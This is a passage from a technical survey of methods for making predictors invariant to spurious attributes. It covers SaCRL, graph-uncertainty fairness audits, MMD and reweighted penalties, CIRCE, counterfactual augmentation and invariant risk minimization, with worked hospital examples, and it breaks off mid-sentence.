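Where records don't settle the graph, differences between environments may help. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, propose a method called SaCRL that selects among three candidate structures during training. It learns a representation φ(X), the features that a network computes from the input, and compares it across environments E. Each candidate implies a different condition:

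- Anti-causal, where the label causes the features: φ(X) ⊥ E | Y
- Confounded-descendant, where the features cause the label and a hidden confounder affects the features: Y ⊥ E | φ(X)
- Confounded-outcome, where the features cause the label and a hidden confounder affects the label: φ(X) ⊥ E

For each condition k, SaCRL computes a violation V_k, a kernel-based measure of dependence that is zero when the condition holds. Training minimizes the prediction loss in the worst environments plus a penalty on the violations, in which condition k has weight

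α_k = exp(−βV_k) / Σ_j exp(−βV_j)

The least violated condition gets the largest weight. Training starts with a small β, which spreads the weight across the candidates, and gradually raises it to concentrate the weight on one. The idea is that an accurate representation can satisfy the condition of the true structure but not the other two. A constant representation would satisfy all three, but the prediction loss rules it out.

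The guarantee requires that the true structure be one of the three candidates and that environments act through hidden confounders without directly changing the relation between X and Y. The environments must also differ in P(X), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X), since otherwise at least one condition is untestable. Faithfulness must hold, meaning the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. The tests that condition on a variable also assume additive noise.

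Under these assumptions, Behnam and Wang bound the probability of choosing the wrong structure by 6 exp(−nη²/(2048κ⁴)). Here n is the number of examples per environment, κ is a constant of the kernel, and η is the smallest violation that an accurate representation incurs under a wrong condition. In real applications, η is unknown. With κ = 1 and η = 0.1, the bound is above 1, and therefore uninformative, until n reaches about 370,000, so the case for SaCRL depends on its experiments.

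On synthetic data from three environments, SaCRL chose the right structure in at least 89% of runs with 2,000 total examples and at least 95% with 5,000. With only two environments, its success rate on 2,000 confounded-descendant examples fell from 89% to 71.5%. On five tests that Behnam and Wang built from published causal networks, SaCRL was right in 75–95% of runs. None of these tests was anti-causal, and Behnam and Wang aimed to keep only tests in which the data clearly violated the wrong condition.

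The results on images are much weaker. In Colored MNIST, a model has to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agrees with the label in 90% and 80% of cases in the two training environments, but in only 10% at test time. SaCRL identified the anti-causal structure in 92% of runs and reached 45.2% accuracy, compared with 27.2% for ordinary training and 21.3% for IRM. This was the best result in the comparison but still below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model must have continued to use colour. CIRCE, which uses the correct condition from the start, reached only 10.3%, so finding the right condition evidently does not guarantee that training will enforce it. Behnam and Wang also chose the strength of the penalty by accuracy in the test environment, which a developer could not do before deployment.

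PACS contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. SaCRL selected the anti-causal structure when the held-out style was paintings or sketches, and the confounded-descendant structure when it was photos or cartoons. The process that produces a picture does not depend on which style researchers hold out, so the selection probably reflects the mix of training styles. Statistical tests rejected all three conditions every time, so Behnam and Wang describe the selected structure as the closest candidate, not the true structure.

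A small gap between the two largest weights is a useful warning sign. On synthetic data, SaCRL was right in 95% of runs when the gap exceeded 0.5 but in only 42% when it was below 0.1. The statistical test for whether any candidate fits is less reliable. When X and Y influenced each other equally, so that no candidate was correct, the test's average p-value was 0.18, too high to reject the hypothesis that one fit.

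SaCRL also looks for invariance to the environment, which is not the same as invariance to Z. Behnam and Wang suggest using a protected attribute as E, but this works only if the attribute has the same place in the graph as an environment. Veitch and colleagues warn that the two kinds of invariance have different causal meanings even when they lead to the same condition. A binary Z would also provide only two environments, and SaCRL was unstable in that setting.

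### Working with many possible graphs

Another option is to keep all the plausible graphs and check whether the conclusion changes between them. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) does this to audit trained classifiers. Drawing a full graph is impractical with many variables (ten allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs), so the auditor only states restrictions, such as that nothing in the data causes a person's age. An algorithm then searches for graphs that fit both the restrictions and the data, and repeats the search on many resamples of the data. For each graph, the method fits a causal model, computes everyone's counterfactual inputs and counts how many predictions change. It reports the average across graphs, with an interval that reflects how much the results vary between them.

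The auditor's restrictions on the causal graph can determine the result. In a synthetic test of a logistic regression, changing the protected attribute from 0 to 1 turned an average of 20.5% of negative predictions positive when the auditor supplied no restrictions, with an interval of 0–60%. When the auditor stated that the attribute comes before the two other inputs, the average rose to 57.9% and the interval narrowed to 50–67%. Forbidding a direct arrow from the attribute to one of the inputs lowered the average to 0.4%, with an interval of 0–6.7%. A narrow interval means that the graphs allowed by the restrictions give similar results, but the restrictions may be wrong.

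Valério and colleagues also audited classifiers trained on the COMPAS data to predict re-offending without race as an input. They required race, age and sex to come before the other variables and not to cause one another. Among white defendants whom a logistic regression predicted would not re-offend, 26.5% would have been predicted to re-offend had they been Black (interval 24.5–29.1%). On US census data, they found no clear evidence of discrimination by sex until they added a similar ordering. They then found, with high confidence, bias against women.

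The search algorithm assumes faithfulness, no hidden common causes and no selection bias. These are strong assumptions for court records, which include only people who were charged. The assumptions also rule out the confounding and selection that Veitch and colleagues use to explain why Y and Z are associated.

Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, applies a similar idea to training. The goal is interventional fairness, a group-level requirement that setting Z to different values not change the distribution of predictions when certain permitted inputs, such as a fitness score for a physically demanding job, are also fixed. Chikahara groups the variables into clusters and learns a graph between the clusters, which takes far fewer statistical tests than learning one over every variable. Several graphs usually remain possible, so the method lists candidate adjustment sets,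 at least one of which is valid for the true graph, and penalizes the largest unfairness measured with any of them. In Chikahara's experiments, this balanced fairness and accuracy better than existing methods.

The guarantee again requires faithfulness, no hidden common causes among the inputs, and clusters that do not create a causal loop. Taking the worst case is reasonable when the candidates are different adjustment sets for the same requirement. It would be a poor way to choose between the anti-causal and causal graphs of Veitch and colleagues, because the first implies equalized odds and the second demographic parity, and these conflict for a binary label when base rates differ. An analyst who is unsure of the causal direction will usually do better to find out how the labels were made.

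## Train with a penalty when the attribute is labelled

When the training data record Z, a developer can build the condition from the causal graph into the quantity that training minimizes:

average loss + λ × penalty

The penalty measures how far the predictions are from meeting the condition, and is zero when they meet it. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. A very large λ pushes training towards a constant predictor, which meets every independence condition but is useless. The finished predictor takes only X as input, so a hospital can use it without recording Z.

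A neural network computes f(X) in its last layer from a representation φ(X). Makar and D'Amour apply the penalty to φ(X), while Veitch and colleagues apply it to the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. Penalizing φ(X) is stricter, because every prediction computed from a representation independent of Z is also independent of Z, but f(X) can be independent of Z even when φ(X) is not.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

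The penalty needs a distance between two distributions, such as the predictions for women and the predictions for men. Comparing averages is not enough. Suppose a model gives every woman a 50% chance of disease, but gives half of the men 0% and the other half 100%. The averages match, although the model treats the two groups very differently. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages of many functions of the prediction and takes the largest gap:

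MMD(P, Q) = sup over ω in Ω of (E_P[ω] − E_Q[ω])

P and Q are the two distributions, and Ω is a set of functions. The function ω(a) = a gives the gap between average predictions, which is zero in this example. The function ω(a) = a² averages 0.25 for the women and 0.5 for the men, which shows that the two distributions differ.

In practice, Ω comes from a kernel k(a, b), a measure of similarity between two predictions or representations. The usual choice is the radial basis function, exp(−‖a − b‖²/2γ²), which is 1 when a and b are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth γ sets how quickly it falls. With this kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and nobody has to search through Ω, because

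MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

where a and a′ are independent draws from P, and b and b′ from Q. This is the average similarity within the two groups minus the similarity between them. A computer can estimate it from the examples in a batch, the small sample of data used for one training step, and adjust the network to reduce it.

For a yes-or-no predictor, MMD² = 2(1 − c)(p − q)², where p and q are the shares of positive predictions in the two groups and c is the kernel's value for two different answers.

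### Marginal, conditional and reweighted penalties

For binary Y and Z, the two conditions from the causal graph lead to two penalties:

marginal = MMD² between f(X) given Z = 0 and f(X) given Z = 1

conditional = the sum, over y = 0 and y = 1, of MMD² between f(X) given Z = 0, Y = y and f(X) given Z = 1, Y = y

The marginal penalty enforces demographic parity, which fits the causal direction with confounding. The conditional penalty enforces equalized odds, which fits both the anti-causal direction and purely spurious selection. Veitch and colleagues use the MMD instead of its square, and both are zero in the same cases. If Z has m values, comparing every pair takes m(m − 1)/2 terms. With ten hospitals, the marginal penalty would need 45 terms, and the conditional penalty would need 45 for each label.

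For anti-causal problems, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, propose another route. They give each training example the weight

u(y, z) = P(y)P(z) / P(y, z)

and use the weights in both the loss and a marginal penalty. The weighted data imitate a population in which Y and Z are unrelated. In that population, features that depend only on the disease are independent of Z, so the marginal penalty no longer conflicts with the graph.

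In the running example, Y equals Z in 90% of cases. The two combinations where Y equals Z each make up 45% of the data and get a weight of 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56. The two where Y differs from Z each make up 5% and get a weight of 0.25/0.05 = 5. After weighting, all four combinations are equally common, so the marker is independent of disease. The predictor with the lowest weighted loss gives an 80% probability of disease when the sign is present and 20% when it is absent.

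The next table gives the three penalties, each divided by 2(1 − c), for four rules. The "equal shares" rule from the previous section returns "diseased" for half of each group.

| Rule | Accuracy in training | Marginal | Conditional | Reweighted marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the sign | 80% | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the marker | 90% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Equal shares | 57% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
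| Follow the sign if the marker is present, otherwise toss a coin | 65% | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0 |

The unweighted marginal penalty is wrong for this graph because it is positive for the sign rule and zero for the equal-shares rule, which uses the marker as evidence against disease. Makar and colleagues prove more generally, for linear models, that when Y and Z are associated, any unweighted penalty strict enough to bring the MMD near zero rules out the best risk-invariant predictor. The developer then has to trade accuracy for invariance, and the weights remove this trade-off.

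The last row shows that a reweighted penalty of zero does not guarantee equalized odds. The coin rule detects 80% of sick patients with the marker and 50% of those without it, but an opposite gap among healthy patients cancels this gap in the penalty. The coin rule has a higher weighted loss than the sign rule, so minimizing the loss favours the sign rule.

### Weights and small batches

With unlimited data, the weights alone would be enough, since the best predictor for the weighted population already ignores the marker. With limited data, they make training noisy. In a set of 1,000 images from the running example, about 100 belong to the rare combinations, and these 100 supply half of the total weight. One mislabelled image among them counts as much as nine common ones. The average squared weight is

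0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5² ≈ 2.8

If the losses have the same average and spread in all four groups, the variance of the weighted average loss is 2.8 times that of an unweighted average. The 1,000 images then give an estimate about as precise as 360 equally weighted images would. If Y equalled Z in 99% of cases, the weight on the rare combinations would be 50, and the estimate would be about as precise as one from 40 equally weighted images. In the X-rays of Zhang and colleagues, the association was perfect, so the rare combinations never occurred and their weights are undefined. The conditional penalty fails there too, because it needs both sick and healthy patients from each group.

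Makar and colleagues add the MMD penalty to reduce this noise. They analyze linear models, in which f depends on a weighted sum w·x of the input features. Let Δ be the average change in the input when Z changes. If the reweighted MMD is at most τ, the part of w along Δ has length at most τ/‖Δ‖. The penalty directly limits how much the model uses the marker, so the model does not have to learn from a few rare images that the marker is useless. The penalty helps most when Z changes the input in a conspicuous and consistent way, as when Z determines the background of a photograph.

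They tested this on pictures that show a water bird or a land bird against a background of water or land. In training, bird and background matched 90% of the time. The reweighted penalty gave the best results, especially when the match rate at test time was far from 90%, and an ablation showed that most of the gain came from weighting the penalty. Strictly enforcing an unweighted penalty gave a fairly robust but inaccurate model. Random flips and rotations, a common way to make image models more robust, do not change the background, so they did not stop the model from using it as a shortcut.

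For these results, the researchers used backgrounds they had selected by hand because many of the originals were hard to tell apart. With the full set of backgrounds, the reweighted penalty still did best when bird and background were correlated, but its earlier advantage disappeared when they were uncorrelated.

A different weakness of the conditional penalty is that each batch must contain enough examples of every combination of Y and Z. Makar and colleagues point out that if 10% of patients are sick, a batch of 16 contains only about two of them, and the penalty must still split those by their value of Z. The chest X-ray data of Makar and D'Amour contained 3% sick men, or about two in each batch of 64. On those data, the reweighted penalty was more stable than the conditional one. Veitch and colleagues used batches of 1,024 reviews, in which even the rarest combination had about 150 examples.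 The larger number of examples probably explains much of the conditional penalty's success in their experiments.

Makar and D'Amour suggest choosing between the two penalties by comparing the conditional MMD on training and validation data. A large gap means the estimates from small slices are unreliable, so the reweighted penalty is probably better.

### Penalties for continuous attributes and labels

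Slicing by label is impossible if Y is continuous, such as a blood pressure or a camera angle, because hardly any two examples share a value. Kernel measures of conditional independence avoid the slices. Park and Muandet (2020), in *A Measure-Theoretic Approach to Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings*, define one called HSCIC. Applied to equalized odds, it is

HSCIC = ‖μ(f(X), Z | Y) − μ(f(X) | Y) ⊗ μ(Z | Y)‖

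Each μ is an average of kernel features that represents a distribution. The first term represents the joint distribution of f(X) and Z given Y, and the second represents what that distribution would be if f(X) and Z were independent given Y. With a suitable kernel, the difference is zero for almost every Y exactly when f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* (Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of HSCIC as a training penalty.

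All three averages require a regression on Y, and two of them involve f(X), which changes at every training step. The computer therefore has to repeat two regressions on every batch, where there is little data to estimate them. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, need only one regression, which they run before training. Their measure, CIRCE, rests on the fact that φ(X) ⊥ Z | Y holds exactly when

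E[g(φ(X)) × (h(Z, Y) − E[h(Z, Y) | Y])] = 0

for all square-integrable functions g and h. The expression in the inner brackets is a residual, the part of h that Y does not predict. It does not involve X, so it stays the same throughout training.

In the running example, take h(Z, Y) = Z. Among sick patients the average of Z is 0.9, so the residual is 0.1 for those with Z = 1 and −0.9 for those with Z = 0. The sign is equally common in both groups, so its average product with the residual is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0. For the marker, which is present only when Z = 1, the average product is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. CIRCE makes this comparison for a rich set of kernel features. Because these include features of Y, a gap among the sick cannot cancel an opposite gap among the healthy.

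The regression needs its own set of labelled pairs (Y, Z), but not the corresponding images. Even in a favourable case, its error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of pairs, so halving the error takes 16 times as many pairs.

Pogodin and colleagues compared CIRCE with HSCIC and with GCM, a simpler penalty on the covariance between residuals. In a synthetic test with one-dimensional variables, all three reduced the variance of a prediction across counterfactual values of Z from 0.18 to less than 0.00001. The squared error rose from 0.0002 to about 0.2 because the model could no longer use Z. When Y had 20 dimensions, HSCIC failed completely and GCM lost more accuracy than CIRCE. CIRCE also did slightly better than HSCIC at estimating the camera's position from photographs of faces without relying on the lighting. Its advantage does not extend to every problem, since it failed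 on Behnam and Wang's coloured digits.

### Adversarial training and counterfactual pairs

Veitch and colleagues chose MMD for concreteness and note that any method that enforces the right independence would work, including adversarial training from the fairness literature. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict Z from φ(X), while the main network learns to predict Y and to make the second network's predictions worse. For equalized odds, the second network also receives Y, so φ(X) helps it only by carrying information about Z beyond what Y provides. Adversarial training doesn't require choosing a kernel, but a second network that is too weak or poorly trained can miss a remaining dependence. As with MMD, the right penalty depends on the causal graph, because training the second network without Y enforces demographic parity instead of equalized odds.

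All these methods enforce a condition on groups, so even a perfect penalty would not rule out the speck predictor. Counterfactual pairs constrain individual predictions. A developer takes an input, changes what Z affects, and either adds the edited version to the training data with the same label (counterfactual data augmentation) or penalizes the difference between the predictions for the original and edited versions. Paid writers, generative models or simple rules, such as swapping male and female names, can produce the edits.

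In the running example, the developer would copy every image with the marker added or removed. In the enlarged data set the marker is unrelated to disease, just as after reweighting, but no image needs a weight of 5. The method would work even if Y and Z always matched in the original data. It would also reveal that the speck predictor's output changes whenever the marker does.

Veitch and colleagues point out that counterfactual versions of a text are often hard to obtain, and that a model may not generalize from the edits it has seen. They cite Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), who found that augmenting a data set of sentence pairs with such edits did not improve generalization. Keeping the original label on an edited text can also be a mistake. If enthusiasm makes a reviewer add useful detail, a less enthusiastic version of the review would be shorter and might deserve fewer "helpful" votes.

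A developer can also leave the model as it is and edit the inputs at the time of use. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, create a version of each text for every value of Z and average the model's predictions:

f̄(x) = Σ_z w_z f(x with Z set to z)

If the weights do not depend on the original Z, neither does the average. In the running example, the ordinary predictor returns 97% for an image with the sign and the marker, and 31% for one with the sign alone. With equal weights, the average is 64% with the sign and 36% without it. This ranks the images correctly, but the correct probabilities are 80% and 20%. To get these, each weight must equal the probability of that Z in the training data, given whether the sign is present. When it is, the weights are 0.74 and 0.26, and the average is 0.74 × 97% + 0.26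 × 31% ≈ 80%.

For a language model, Matton and colleagues estimate these weights from the probability the model assigns to each edited text. This requires the model's text probabilities to match the training distribution and the edits to differ only in Z. Their procedure runs three checks on unlabelled data and uses equal weights if any check fails.

They tested it on six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. One task was to tell attorneys from paralegals in short biographies, after fine-tuning on data in which gender predicted the job 95% of the time. For models trained to predict the whole text as well as the label, the average AUC on test data with the association reversed was 0.271 without edits and 0.930 with them, close to the 0.938 of models fine-tuned on balanced data. The other task was grading mathematical solutions to which a user's opinion had been added. For models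 fine-tuned only on the grades, the edits raised the AUC from 0.077 to 0.676, well below the 0.791 from balanced data. The comparison covered balanced fine-tuning and other test-time methods but not MMD penalties, so it does not show which approach is best for a developer who can retrain the model.

The methods differ in the data they need and in what they cost:

| Method | Needs besides X and Y | Extra cost |
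|---|---|---|
| Conditional MMD | Z for the training data, with every combination of Y and Z in each batch | comparing pairs of examples in each batch |
| Reweighted MMD | Z for the training data, with every combination somewhere in the data | the same, plus noisier training if the association is strong |
| HSCIC | Z for the training data | regressions on every batch |
| CIRCE | Z for the training data and a separate set of pairs (Y, Z) | one regression before training |
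| Adversarial training | Z for the training data | training a second network |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | a reliable way to edit Z | producing the edits and training on them |
| Averaging over edits at the time of use | a reliable way to edit Z, but no training data | edits and several predictions for every new input |

Conditional MMD with large batches is the simplest choice when Y and Z have few values and every combination is reasonably common. Reweighting works better with small batches. Edits are better when Z has a precise and isolated effect on the input, such as adding an opinion to the end of a question.

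### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Developers usually choose settings such as λ by accuracy on validation data. Here that would favour too small a λ, because the validation data reward the shortcut too. Measuring the MMD on the training data is no solution either, since a network can overfit the penalty just as it can overfit the labels. Makar and D'Amour follow a procedure from Makar and colleagues that needs no data from another source:

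1. Set aside 25% of the data for validation and divide it into five folds.
2. Train a model for each combination of λ and the kernel bandwidth γ.
3. Compute each model's penalty on every fold, in the same form as in training, and use a t-test to check whether the average differs from zero. Discard the model if it does (p < 0.05).
4. Among the remaining models, choose the one with the lowest validation loss.

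They tried all nine combinations of 10³, 10⁵ and 10⁷ for λ and 10, 100 and 1,000 for γ. Each model took about 2.5 hours to train on a single graphics processor, or about 75 hours for the 30 models behind their results. In the bird experiment, Makar and colleagues found that this procedure gave more robust models than ordinary validation.

The t-test is a rough filter. With five folds, a model fails only if its average penalty exceeds about 1.2 times the standard deviation between folds. A noisy penalty therefore makes it easier for a dependent model to pass, a particular concern with small slices. The estimator also cannot be negative, so chance alone gives a perfectly invariant model a positive average. A developer with enough data should use larger folds and check the size of the remaining penalty as well as the p-value.

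### The 2021 stress tests

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on BERT, an early language model that is very small by current standards. They fine-tuned it many times, using either the marginal or the conditional penalty and varying λ from 0 to 128.

One experiment used Amazon clothing reviews, where the label Y was whether the review gave four or five stars. The researchers drew an artificial attribute Z at random and added one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the", depending on Z. They then selected reviews so that Y equalled Z in only 30% of cases, which made the suffix a useful clue to Y. The problem is anti-causal, as with the film reviews. Swapping the suffixes produces an exact counterfactual, so the researchers could measure directly how often changing Z reversed the prediction.

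The conditional penalty, which matches this graph, reduced the share of reversed predictions to 1.4% with little effect on accuracy. With the marginal penalty, the share was 2.8% at best, and strong marginal penalties greatly reduced accuracy, as the equal-shares rule does in the running example.

Two other experiments used ordinary reviews, with the star rating as a stand-in for sentiment (Z). In the anti-causal version, the model predicted whether the product had a "Clothing" tag. In the causal version, it predicted whether readers found the review helpful, and the researchers created confounding by setting different thresholds of "helpful" votes for positive and negative reviews. The stress test swapped positive and negative adjectives. In both versions, models with a lower value of the matching penalty changed their predicted probabilities less. On the anti-causal reviews, the marginal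 penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps than it was without a penalty. The matching penalties also improved accuracy when the association between Y and Z changed.

The artificial suffixes are the cleaner test, but they are an unusually easy shortcut to remove because they carry no meaning. The adjective swaps are closer to real use but less exact. Fawkes and Evans give a theoretical reason for caution. Among discrete causal models that satisfy the required independences, the counterfactually invariant ones have measure zero, so a model picked at random would almost never be invariant. But training does not pick a model at random, and it can come close to invariance, as the 1.4% result shows.

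Image experiments also support the claim that the penalty has to match the graph. In the bird experiment, the unweighted marginal penalty reduced accuracy, and on chest X-rays it led the network to use sex in the opposite direction. These two studies do not independently confirm the stress tests, because Alexander D'Amour is an author of both and of the stress-test paper, and because they measured performance under changed associations instead of editing individual inputs.

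## Train from several environments when the attribute is not labelled

Every penalty in the previous section requires a record of Z, and the edit-based methods require a reliable way to change Z. A hospital network may have neither, for example because nobody has noticed that one patient group's images carry a marker. But it usually knows which hospital each image came from, so it can treat each hospital as an environment. If the marker's association with disease varies between hospitals while the sign's association stays the same, a developer can train a model to ignore the marker without recording Z.

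### Invariant causal prediction

In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen applied this idea to measured variables in a method called invariant causal prediction. The method assumes that environments can differ in any way except in how the direct causes of Y produce Y. For each subset of the variables, it fits a regression for Y in every environment and tests whether the residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted values, have the same distribution in all of them. The set of direct causes passes this test, but a set that includes an effect of Y usually fails if the environments differ enough.

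As Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues explain in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), this approach does not suit images. The number of subsets doubles with every variable, so 20 variables already give about a million, and causal relations hold between the things in a picture, not between its pixels. The test on residuals can also be too strict. In one of their examples, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

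X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The environments differ in σ². A regression on X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in all of them. A regression on both variables gives X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 when σ² = 10 and 0.95 when σ² = 20. Ordinary training therefore relies almost entirely on X₂, and its predictions go badly wrong if something other than Y changes X₂. Invariant causal prediction also fails to select X₁, because the residuals of the regression on X₁ have variance σ², which differs between environments.

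### The IRM objective

IRM drops the requirement on residuals and lets the model learn its own features. It trains a representation φ and a classifier w, which turns φ(X) into a prediction, by solving a problem with two levels:

minimize Σ_e R_e(w ∘ φ) over φ and w
subject to: w has the lowest R_e of any classifier on φ, in every training environment e

R_e is the risk in environment e. At the inner level, each environment has its own best classifier for a given φ, and one classifier must be best in all of them. At the outer level, training chooses the most accurate combination that meets this constraint. For the usual losses, the constraint means that the average of Y given φ(X) is the same in every environment where that value of φ(X) occurs. For a yes-or-no label, Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, writes it as

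Y ⊥ E | φ(X)

which is calibration by group with environments as the groups.

Suppose the images in the running example come from two hospitals. Half of the patients at each are sick, but Y equals Z in 90% of cases at hospital A and 80% at hospital B. The chance of disease is then:

| What the representation shows | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| marker present | 90% | 80% |
| sign present | 80% | 80% |
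| sign and marker both present | 97% | 94% |
| sign present, marker absent | 31% | 50% |

If φ contains the marker, with or without the sign, no single classifier is best at both hospitals. IRM therefore drops the marker and keeps the sign. A constant φ also meets the constraint, because the disease rate is 50% at both hospitals, but it has a higher loss.

### The gradient penalty

Solving the two-level problem directly is impractical because every candidate φ requires a new optimization in each environment. Penalizing the distance between a common classifier and each environment's best one does not work as a substitute in the example with X₁ and X₂. If φ multiplies X₂ by a small number c, the best classifier compensates with a coefficient proportional to 1/c. The distance therefore grows as c approaches zero and drops suddenly when c is exactly zero, so training in small steps cannot find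 that point.

Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed IRMv1, in which φ outputs the prediction itself and the classifier only multiplies it by a fixed number, w = 1:

minimize Σ_e [R_e(φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w·φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²]

For a yes-or-no label, φ outputs the log-odds of disease. The slope is zero when making all predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that environment.

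One predictor uses only the marker and gives an 85% chance of disease when the marker is present, which is the average over the two hospitals. It is underconfident at hospital A and overconfident at hospital B, so the slope is about −0.087 at A and +0.087 at B, and the penalty is 0.015. Another predictor uses only the sign and gives an 80% chance when the sign is present. Its slope is zero at both hospitals, so its penalty is zero, but its loss, summed over the hospitals, is higher by 0.155. The sign predictor therefore has a lower IRMv1 objective than the marker predictor only if λ is above about 10.

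### Colored MNIST

To test IRMv1, Arjovsky and colleagues created Colored MNIST, the coloured-digit task that Behnam and Wang later used. They reversed the labels of a random 25% of images, then assigned colours to match the resulting label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

The digit corresponds to the sign in the running example, and the colour corresponds to the marker. Because of the reversed labels, even a model that recognises every digit predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time, so colour is the better predictor in both training environments. The next table gives the average accuracy over ten runs.

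| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 came close to the model trained without colour. But *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRMv1's settings partly by accuracy in the test environment, and chose the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily. The result shows that IRMv1 can find the stable feature, but not that a developer could have picked the right settings before deployment. IRM did far worse in Behnam and Wang's comparison.

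### IRM and counterfactual invariance

In the anti-causal graph, a counterfactually invariant predictor satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, so the distribution of its predictions given the disease Y is the same for every value of the attribute Z. IRM instead requires Y ⊥ E | φ(X), so the distribution of the disease given the features φ(X) is the same in every environment E.

The difference matters when hospitals have different disease rates. Suppose the rate is 50% at hospital A and 20% at hospital B. At both, the sign appears in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, so it has the same distribution given Y. At hospital B, however, the chance of disease given the sign is

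(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%

instead of 80%. A predictor that uses only the sign is still counterfactually invariant, yet it fails IRM's condition.

IRM can even favour a predictor that follows the marker. Suppose that at both hospitals 90% of patients with Z = 1 are sick and 10% of the others are, but patients with Z = 1 make up half of the patients at A and one in eight at B. The disease rates are again 50% at A and 20% at B. For each of the four kinds of image, the chance of disease is now the same at both hospitals. The predictor from ordinary training, which follows the marker, therefore meets IRM's condition, and a predictor that uses only the sign does not.

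We can fix both examples by reweighting each hospital's cases so that half are sick. The chance of disease given the sign then becomes 80% at both hospitals. In the second example, the chance given the marker becomes 90% at A and 97% at B, so IRM rejects the marker. Reweighting suits the anti-causal graph, where P(X₀ | Y) is stable. In the causal direction, it could break a relation that was already stable.

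Colored MNIST does not show this difference because both labels are equally common in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues note that a method that matches the distribution of features given the label could, in principle, solve it equally well, but that such a method, unlike IRM, would fail if the mix of digits changed between environments.

### Why an environment is not the attribute

An environment label records where an example came from, whereas Z is a property of the example that can change the input. In the two-hospital example, each hospital treats both patient groups. IRM works in the first version of that example because the association between Y and Z differs between hospitals. If the association were 90% at both, the data would not distinguish the marker from a stable feature, and IRM would keep the marker. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to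 text classification, states that the method's crucial assumption is that spurious correlations vary across the training environments while the relations that matter for the task do not.

Using Z itself as the environment, even when it is available, would defeat the purpose in the running example. The chance of disease given the sign is 97% among patients with Z = 1 and 31% among the others, so IRM would reject the sign. But it would accept a representation that contains the marker. The marker is always present in one environment and never in the other, so no value of φ(X) would occur in both and IRM would have nothing to compare.

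Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that patient groups or other social groups could serve as environments. The best way to treat people with similar relevant features would then be the same in every group. This aim is coherent, but it differs from counterfactual invariance.

### Too few environments

With several shortcuts, IRM may combine unstable features into one that looks stable. Suppose that, at hospital A, the brightness of an image averages +1 for the sick and −1 for the healthy, while its contrast averages 0 for both groups. At hospital B, contrast averages +1 for the sick and −1 for the healthy, while brightness averages 0 for both. Each feature also varies randomly with variance 1. The sum of the two then averages +1 for the sick and −1 for the healthy at both hospitals, with the same spread. IRM therefore lets the model use the sum alongside the sign of disease, which lowers the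 loss. At a third hospital, where brightness and contrast both average −1 for the sick and +1 for the healthy, the sum would average −2 for the sick and mislead the model.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved a general result for linear models with normally distributed features. If there are more environments than unstable feature dimensions, any useful predictor that meets IRM's constraint ignores all unstable features, apart from degenerate cases. Otherwise, some predictor that uses unstable features meets the constraint and has a lower loss than the best predictor without them, so IRM selects a predictor that relies on unstable features. Sometimes a predictor that uses only unstable features does better in training than the best invariant predictor.

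This requirement is hard to meet for images, which may have thousands of unstable features. An earlier theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues also requires many environments, roughly d − r + d/r for an input with d dimensions and a linear representation of rank r, or about 100 if d = 100 and r = 10. They reported that two environments were often enough in their experiments, and suggested that in such problems only the causal features can match across environments.

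Kamath and colleagues give this reply some support. They consider inputs with finitely many values and environments that differ in a parameter θ, such as the strength of the association between Y and Z. If every probability is an analytic function of θ (one that a power series describes), almost any two environments are enough for full IRM to identify every predictor that is invariant for all θ. If the probabilities are only continuous in θ, even infinitely many environments may not be enough, because the probabilities can depend on θ differently outside the range those environments cover.

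A method can find every invariant predictor and still not choose the best one. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two invariant predictors. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies by environment. If θ is negative in all training environments, IRM chooses the second, which does worse than the first wherever θ is positive.

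### A nonlinear failure

More flexible models create a different problem. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves well on almost all the training data and badly elsewhere. They draw a ball around the typical unstable features of each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of its examples. The predictor uses only stable features inside the balls and does what an ordinarily trained model would do outside them.

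In the simplified version of their theorem, the share of training data outside the balls is at most

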